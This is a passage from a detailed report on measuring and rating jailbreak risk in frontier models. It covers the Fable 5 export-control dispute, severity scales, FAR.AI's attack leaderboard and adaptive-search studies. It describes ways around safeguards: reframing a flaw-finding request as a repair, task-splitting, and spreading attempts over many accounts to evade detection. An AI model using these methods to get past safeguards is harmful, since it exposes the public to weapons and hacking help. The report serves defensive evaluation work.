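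Operators can still use the measure if they hold more of the conditions fixed. At each release, they could give the same team the same requests, access and success criterion, and record times for known and new attacks separately. If a known attack works within minutes, that is a maintenance failure that regression tests should have caught. The hours a team takes to find a new attack give a rough idea of how soon another skilled group might find something similar.

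Making jailbreaks take longer to find is useful even though it doesn't end the risk. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and other organisations time to prepare. This works only for models that the developer hosts. With open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, an attacker can cheaply undo the refusal training and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

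### Exemption from bans and other gaps

Companies often exempt testers' accounts from bans, because a tester who kept triggering the classifiers would otherwise lose access before finding much. The institute developed and ran its February attack on OpenAI's classifier from exempt accounts. The attack required hundreds of thousands of requests, and the institute notes that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned.

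The exemption makes the attack easier than it would be for an outsider, who would have to open new accounts, send fewer suspicious requests or accept long interruptions. Access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels makes it easier still. So the institute's team probably needed fewer hours than the same people would need as ordinary customers. Such a test also provides almost no evidence about d, the share of successes that the operator detects in time, in the residual-risk formula.

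To estimate d, an operator would need a separate exercise on ordinary accounts, with bans and monitoring working normally and the staff who handle alerts unaware of the test. The operator would record how many requests the testers sent before anyone noticed, and whether they had already obtained a harmful answer by then. An exercise with exempt accounts is still better for finding weaknesses, because it lets testers keep going.

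Real attackers also have advantages over the institute. A group with no deadline could spread its attempts over many accounts and several months, keeping each account's activity low enough to look normal. A few testers working for a few days don't produce that pattern, so their exercise can't show whether the operator would detect it. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, but the institute's published results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't measure how well those systems work.

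A test also cannot cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 could not have used the automated technique that the institute announced a year later. The challenge's result was correct for the attacks of its time but became less informative as attackers' methods improved.

The system can also change after the test. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the safeguards described in July. The same safeguards may not protect a new version equally well. Sol's include classifiers that read its internal activations, and OpenAI has to train and tune these separately for each model because activation patterns differ. Likewise, the institute's launch result for Fable 5 doesn't cover the cyber classifier that Anthropic trained after the June dispute. Operators should treat a change to the model, the classifiers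 or the rules as a reason to test again, regardless of when the next exercise is scheduled.

### Assessors who stay inside the company

Outside assessors with continuing access could see changes that a short test misses. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

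It is unclear whether either arrangement covers safeguards against misuse. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. An assessor can study misalignment closely without trying to jailbreak the public chatbot. Until the companies say that the work includes attacks on their misuse safeguards, operators shouldn't treat embedded assessors as a substitute for red-team exercises.

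## A model withdrawn over a jailbreak: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The UK AI Security Institute got past Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards before Anthropic released the model in June 2026, and Anthropic reported this in the system card. Three days after the release, a report from researchers at Amazon led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone until July 1. On the published evidence, the help the Amazon researchers got from the model was probably less dangerous than what the institute had got. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to settle the question.

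### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who completely removed Fable 5's safeguards would have access to much the same abilities.

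The Amazon researchers found a way round some of those safeguards within days. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and the agency replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed.

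Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. Just after 5 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026).

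The order still allowed US citizens in the United States to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for all users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the ban would also have covered the company's own foreign employees. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

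Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the government approved access for a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Officials presumably accepted this because they knew who the users would be. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier.

### What the Amazon report showed

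The most detailed public account of the Amazon report is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a blog post that security expert Katie Moussouris wrote for her company, Luta Security, after reading the report at Anthropic's request. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source software with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to look for security problems, but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

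These scripts are why a repair request can look like an attack. To check that a repair works, a programmer often has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired program, and code that does this can be the start of an exploit. Anthropic confirms that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Officials had reasons to take the report seriously. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that it came from a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, and that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking for cooperation. If an ordinary request really could give the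 public access to Mythos 5's abilities, each day of delay would have lengthened the exposure window.

Anthropic disputed both the evidence and its importance. In its statement on June 12, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. It also said that the flaws shown in a demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested this more fully and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in the report. All eight models it named, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

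Moussouris goes further and denies that the researchers bypassed anything. In her view, finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and nobody can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). CyberScoop reports that dozens of other security professionals also objected to the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their support is better evidence about how much they valued the model than about the jailbreak.

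The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department that issued the order, tested both the original and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no test results. That judgment doesn't settle the dispute, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that an ordinary request gets through.

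The dispute was about how much the demonstration proved. Known and planted flaws let researchers check the model's answers, but they don't show everything a technique can do. Fable 5 may have found only what weaker models could find because the test contained nothing harder. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes use the report's own examples. The press accounts include the NSA's conclusion but not whether the agency tried harder code. Anthropic therefore has the better case about what the researchers obtained, but the public evidence doesn't establish what a more ambitious attacker could have obtained with the same technique.

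### The safety margin

In early July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity request that it trains its classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
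| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk category, and it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

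In Anthropic's view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 reached only into this margin or into ambiguous requests, not into the core behaviours it most wants to block. Widening the margin can increase the number of reported jailbreaks, because people can reword each additional harmless request that the classifiers block, get an answer and report a bypass. An operator that counts bypasses without grading them could conclude that its safeguards had become weaker when it had made them stricter.

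Whether flaw-finding is high-risk or low-risk also depends on whether other available models could find the same flaw, which the request doesn't show. A classifier can estimate this from the kind of code and flaw, but the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The Amazon examples fell close to the line between high and low risk. Searching code for flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use, while repairing known flaws is benign, and the researchers moved from the first to the second by changing the stated purpose.

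### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic says the new classifier fails to block the Amazon technique in fewer than 1% of cases, and that the model may then give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

That fallback limits what the fix achieved, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. For the examples in the report, the new classifier mainly changed which model would answer. It would make a real difference only if the technique also worked on harder flaws that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not, and the published tests do not show whether it did.

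Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier would flag. Even a small increase would affect many people, because harmless coding requests far outnumber attacks. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 receives a million coding requests in a day, 100 of them use the reported technique for harmful ends, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. The ratio would be worse if fewer attackers used the technique.

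In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos access, so when the classifier flags their work they get a weaker model, while attackers can turn to foreign and open-weight models. Before the relaunch, Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful to defenders. The second prediction was right. Anthropic did block the technique, but whether that counts as a meaningful fix depends on whether the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

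The figure of 99% is also easy to misread as the share of all jailbreaks that Fable 5 now stops. It is a conditional probability, the chance that the classifier blocks a request given that the request uses the reported technique. The residual-risk formula needs p, the chance that an attempt of any kind succeeds. If a share q of attempts use the old technique and the rest use a new one, then

p = q × 0.01 + (1 − q) × s

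where s is the new technique's success rate. Suppose s is 40%. While 95% of attackers still use the old technique, p is about 3%, and the few who have switched account for two-thirds of the successes. Once half of them have switched, p is 20.5%. The classifier still blocks 99% of uses of the old technique throughout. Improving that figure to 99.99% would lower p only from 20.5% to about 20%.

Attackers have good reason to switch once a technique stops working, so q should fall after a fix. The new classifier's training data presumably included many examples of the reported technique, and its score on similar examples is weak evidence of how well it would block a technique absent from that data. The next technique may resemble the task-splitting that Trajectory Labs used against Fable 5.1, which the 99% figure doesn't cover. An operator that has fixed a jailbreak should keep measuring the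 known technique's success rate as a regression test and estimate s separately by asking testers to find new techniques.

### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Developers and governments had not agreed on a common scale, although several existed. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example, describes one that scores jailbreaks on how widely people can reuse them and how accurate and specific the resulting answers are.

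In early July Anthropic published a draft of its own, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes as a tool for discussions between companies and governments. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to develop it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels:

- CJS-0, none or informational
- CJS-1, low
- CJS-2, medium
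- CJS-3, high
- CJS-4, critical

An assessor reaches a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes. One axis is capability gain, the advantage over existing tools. It is highest when the jailbroken model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. It is lower when only some of the outputs are good and an expert has to pick them out. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and records CJS-0.

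Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the maximum score, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

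The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a high-severity jailbreak is 25 times as serious as a low-severity one. Adding scores on such a scale is similar to multiplying the underlying quantities, which is what the residual-risk formula does.

Assessors may raise the resulting level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. The draft gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced an output that is dangerous in itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The rule prevents a developer from scoring a jailbreak as high and then assigning it a lower level. But it does not prevent a low score for capability gain at the start, and a zero there ends the whole assessment.

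Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how these rules combine. A jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would have provided a large capability gain. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth score would be zero, lowering the total. An assessor could then raise the level because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example of a dangerous output.

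The same discovery today gives no capability gain, so it scores CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. A severity score needs a date and a list of the tools and models used for comparison, and an operator should rescore an unfixed jailbreak when those tools or models change.

The present-day case also has the same weakness as the argument over the Amazon report. A model that can find Log4Shell without help may be able to find unknown flaws. The zero is correct for the output the assessor saw, but it would be wrong for the technique if the technique also worked on harder code. The assessor would have to test that before scoring the technique.

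### The CNAS axes and later proposals

CNAS proposed four axes on June 26, before Anthropic published its draft. They overlap with Anthropic's but cover more than cybersecurity.

| CNAS axis | Closest axis in Anthropic's draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Universality: one prompt, one domain or several domains | Breadth | Anthropic counts only hacking tasks and targets |
| Depth: a single question, a conversation or a long agentic task | None | Anthropic covers it only indirectly, through ease of weaponisation |
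| Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is | Capability gain | Anthropic sets out the comparison with existing tools in more detail |
| Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability | CNAS also considers how capable those people are |

Depth is CNAS's most useful addition. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 first produced answers to single questions and later some steps of agentic work, and a developer would want to treat those two results differently. Anthropic's draft is more practical in other respects because it has scores and a rule for combining them. CNAS doesn't explain how to weigh a universal but shallow jailbreak against a narrow one that works on long tasks.

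In November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the approach now has support beyond one company, but a proposal doesn't commit developers or governments to act on the scores.

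### Would a scale have led to a better decision?

Anthropic argues that a common standard would help governments decide when to act. Under its draft, the rating of the jailbreak in the Amazon report depends heavily on one disputed score, the capability gain. On the company's evidence, the gain was zero, so the jailbreak was CJS-0 and officials had no reason to restrict the model. If the NSA was right that the guardrails could be stripped away, the gain might have been near the top of the scale. The technique also worked on more than one flaw and took little skill in prompting, so the final level could then have been high.

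People would also have argued over the discoverability score. Under the draft, a technique gets the highest score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The Amazon technique fitted both descriptions, because it was an ordinary request that any programmer might make and a trusted partner had reported it privately.

Officials had also heard the main argument for a low score before the order arrived. Anthropic told them that other models could achieve the same thing, and according to Fortune they were not persuaded. A score would not have made that argument more convincing, especially one from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, and under the draft's rules the incident as the company describes it would get the lowest possible level. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is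 still sound, but someone other than the developer should make the comparison.

Poor relations seem to have mattered as well. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the hasty use of a "blunt instrument" partly to personality differences. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had been hard to reach. A senior official complained that Amodei was said to be at a wellness retreat, while a source close to the company told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that there was no retreat and that executives had been in touch within 15 minutes.

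A severity level also doesn't show how sure the assessor is. Suppose a medium-severity jailbreak counts as 5 units of harm and a critical one as 125. A jailbreak that has a 10% chance of being critical and is otherwise harmless has an expected harm of 12.5 units, more than one that is certainly medium. Officials could therefore reasonably have thought on June 12 that the report was probably minor and still have wanted a short restriction while someone checked. That reasoning doesn't justify leaving the restriction in place for weeks if a comparison with other models could have settled much of the question sooner.

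The scale would have been most useful for deciding what to test. If both sides had accepted capability gain as the deciding factor, the next step would have been to run the technique on harder code and give the same tasks to other models. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would do this testing. The agencies would take in each report, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, assess the severity and decide how much to disclose. An independent result would have given officials a better reason to believe or reject Anthropic's claim.

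Officials would still have needed a range of responses. CNAS suggests matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. The options range from patching the jailbreak or correcting the safeguards more broadly to limiting access to verified users or cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Anthropic's plan is specific mainly about the most severe jailbreaks. The company promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for these as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

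Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, but many security teams don't rely on it alone. They may also use a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw soon, or a decision tree that includes the importance of the affected system. Operators would need similar additions to jailbreak scores before using them to decide whether to patch a model overnight or take it offline.

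Since June, Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. It also now monitors the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. These commitments should help people check the next report faster, but they don't establish who decides if the company and the government disagree again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers still contest the severity of outsiders' findings and set the timetable for fixes themselves. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but chose not to publish it, so operators can't plan around whatever thresholds it contains.

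## The same attacks on every model: FAR.AI's leaderboard and the MLCommons benchmark

Anthropic's bounties and the UK AI Security Institute's tests used different attackers, questions and rules each time, so their results can't be used to rank models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the same large set of attacks against flagship models from four companies. In October, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models on behalf of MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Both tests make comparison fairer, but only for the attacks they include, and FAR.AI left out the kind that works best against strong safeguards.

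### How FAR.AI built its test

The *AI Security Leaderboard* starts from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. FAR.AI took most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums, then rewrote them because companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate in public. Twenty-three of the blocks carry the harmful request and can work alone, while the others disguise the request or add something around it. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

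FAR.AI tried 1,500 of these. Software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500, favouring blocks that had worked before. Both sets were spread evenly over the 23 core blocks. All the attacks were static, though some included a scripted follow-up message.

The 360 harmful requests cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking, with 72 requests in each domain. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, though the wording states no bad intent. The other half state a harmful aim openly. Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so FAR.AI used a three-stage filter, applied separately to each model and domain:

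1. Try the attack on 8 requests, and continue if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it universal if at least 54 succeed, which is 75%.

The filter itself should wrongly reject few universal jailbreaks. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time and the second more than 99% of the time.

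### Two models broke and two did not

FAR.AI counted an attack once if it was universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

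Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any model, so someone who did would probably do better. But both sets exposed much the same weak domains in each model (a rank correlation of 0.93). An inexpensive random search therefore seems good enough to find where safeguards are weak, though it badly understates how often a skilled attacker would get through.

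Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either of the weak models, Gemini and Grok. One likely reason is that both companies had put separate filters on biology. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biological ones before the model could answer, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Neither service blocked any of the hacking requests at that stage, so only the model itself could refuse them.

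The other possible reason is the grader. Three automated scorers, all running on a small OpenAI model, rated how far each answer complied, whether it was relevant and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a successful attack. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the grader counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

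Missing a quarter of the successes matters more than it sounds, because of the 75% threshold. If an attack really works on a share t of requests, the grader will on average record a share

m = 0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

For an attack's measured success rate, m, to reach 75%, its true rate, t, has to be about 98%. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% and not count as universal. They can't be spread that evenly, since ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. But the grader probably still missed some universal jailbreaks, and finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in hacking, where it missed only 11.4% of successes.

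The grader's miss rate for the two strongest models is unknown. The hand-checked sample included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a real jailbreak, so the sample couldn't show how often the grader misses one. None of this threatens the ranking, because the gap between hundreds and zero is too large, but it does affect how much the zeros can reassure an operator.

FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct. A universal jailbreak on its leaderboard gets detailed, relevant answers, and some of them may be wrong.

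### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it had spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The average is a poor guide to what a real attacker would spend, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop on finding it. It also counts ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries.

An appendix to the report therefore works out a second price, for an attacker who tests one attack at a time. This attacker tries each attack on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 requests and stops at the first attack that succeeds on at least 75% of them. The number 103 is the sample needed to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an attack at 75% and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one at 85%. The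 expected cost is

C = a × n × (V / W) × r

where a is the price of one attempt, n the average number of attempts spent on each attack, V the number of attacks in the pool, W the number of those expected to pass both checks, and r a correction that grows when the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

Grok 4.5 then costs between $102 and $206 to break in each of its four weak domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. If the attacker skips the quick check on 8 requests, the prices rise to $719–$954 for Grok and about $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The models rank in the same order under every method, but the order of the domains changes. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok in hacking, the lowest price given for Grok anywhere, yet hacking is the most expensive of Grok's four weak domains under the second method.

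For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI replaces the zero with 3, which gives a floor of roughly $14,200, because if a pool held three working attacks on average, a test would still find none about 5% of the time. The floor is the same for every model and domain with no successes, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show that one clean result is stronger than another. If FAR.AI had drawn twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the floor would have roughly doubled with no change in the safeguards. The "hundredfold" gap in the headlines is between two measured prices and a floor that depends on the size of the test.

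An attacker could spend less than $14,200, because that figure is a bound on the average cost and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first draw. An attacker with the expert's judgment would also pay less. The formula counts only the charge for using the model. It leaves out the labour of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's and any accounts lost to bans, both of which would raise the cost.

The prices are most useful for comparing an attacker's options. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, so jailbreaking Fable 5 helps mainly with tasks that Grok 4.5 isn't capable enough to do. FAR.AI similarly concludes that the industry is only as safe as its weakest widely available models.

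### What a thousand failures can rule out

Suppose a share q of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks against some model. The chance that n random draws contain none of them is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that a clean result leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the 95% upper bound on q is about 0.3%.

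That is a low rate, but FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The result for Fable 5 is compatible with anywhere from zero to several hundred thousand universal jailbreaks among those combinations. To lower the bound to one in a million, FAR.AI would have to draw three million attacks without a success.

The limit is higher for any single kind of attack. Each of the 23 core blocks appeared in about 43 random draws, so the limit for each is three divided by 43, or 7%. A block that works in one combination out of 15 would therefore still have a fair chance of going unnoticed. Grader errors would also raise the overall limit, from 0.3% to 0.6% if the grader missed half of the universal jailbreaks in the sample.

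All of this holds only for attacks drawn in the same way. The expert's 500 attacks were not a random sample, so their failure against Fable 5 is useful evidence, but there is no equivalent formula for it. The 1,000 draws set no limit for attacks built from blocks outside the 67. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, the model family in which FAR.AI found none. The two results don't conflict, because the institute's testers could adapt their attacks.

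FAR.AI left out such adaptive attacks because of the cost. Each one needs its own search against the live model, which is affordable for a few requests but not for 1,500 attacks on hundreds of requests. FAR.AI acknowledges that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters least for Grok and Gemini, which failed anyway, and most for the two models that passed. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It is useful mainly for models that fail, because a failure proves that the company has a problem which other companies have largely solved.

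### What adaptive attacks add

An automated study that first appeared in June 2026 gives some idea of the difference. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and later added Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and fraud to hacking and child exploitation. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

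| Share of attempts that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Adaptive search succeeded about 50 times as often as fixed disguises against Opus 4.8 and about 140 times as often against Fable 5. This comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, since one adaptive attempt can use many prompts and a fixed disguise uses one. But a tester who tried only fixed disguises, even 47,000 times per model as Franco did, would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to break.

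The searches were also short, at most three steps, and against the two Fable models just over half of the successes came at the first step. Much of the advantage may therefore come from writing a new prompt for each request, and only part of it from learning from refusals. FAR.AI's method can't write new prompts either, because it puts every request into the same wrapping.

Franco's successes are mostly narrow jailbreaks, and none had to pass FAR.AI's 75% test. They also fall largely outside the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers guard most closely. On hacking requests, adaptive search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% against Fable 5. So the study doesn't establish that a cheap automated search would get weapons or hacking help from Fable 5. It does show that a model with a clean result against static attacks can still fail hundreds of times against adaptive ones.

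The last row of the table qualifies Fable 5's advantage. The model gave no reply to 44% of the attempts in the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, adaptive search broke the two models almost equally often. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search comes from declining to engage. This makes no difference to residual risk, because a request that gets no reply does no harm. But much of the protection may depend on blocking, so an operator who loosens the blocks to help ordinary users could raise the attack success rate.

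### When a new version is easier to break

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, with the same attacks two weeks apart. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more against it overall. A company that tested only biology would have reported a clear improvement, but customers who took this to mean that Grok 4.5 was safer in general would have been wrong about the other four domains.

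The leaderboard doesn't allow the same comparison for Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, and when both versions score zero, the test can't show which is stronger. Franco's study used a harder test that did find differences. With the persuasive rewordings and adaptive searches pooled, attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

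Most of that rise came from the simplest of the attacks, a single persuasive rewording, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model in the later round, however, and it may have been more persuasive. Franco argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate of adaptive search on child safety fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker should not lower the success rate. Anthropic's own review also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more open to legitimate-looking framings. It is therefore fairly credible that Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable overall, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker, but Franco has not done this.

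These two cases are the best argument for repeating a red-team exercise at every release, including minor ones, and for reporting each subject separately. Averages across subjects would have hidden Grok's improvement in biology and Fable 5.1's in child safety, along with the losses elsewhere. An operator could follow FAR.AI's design by adding a fresh random draw of attacks to its regression tests. The developer can't have trained on the exact prompts in a new draw, though training on their building blocks would still improve the results.

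Some outside testers already run the same attacks on many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how 54 models performed on the same private chemical and biological jailbreak tests, and adds new models as they are released. In November 2026, attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time in chemistry and 2.9% in biology, and against Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% and 6.2% of the time. Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which people could adapt their attacks. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against even the most resistant of the 24 models, and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

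### Ordinary harms and the MLCommons benchmark

FAR.AI looked only at weapons and hacking, where companies have put most of their effort. A general-purpose chatbot also gets requests about fraud, hatred, self-harm and other people's private lives. The MLCommons benchmark covers 11 such categories, including weapons, with 24 requests in each. Maple and colleagues sent the 264 requests first as they were and then inside known jailbreaks, one message at a time. They report results for 11 attacks, having dropped a twelfth that their grader couldn't handle.

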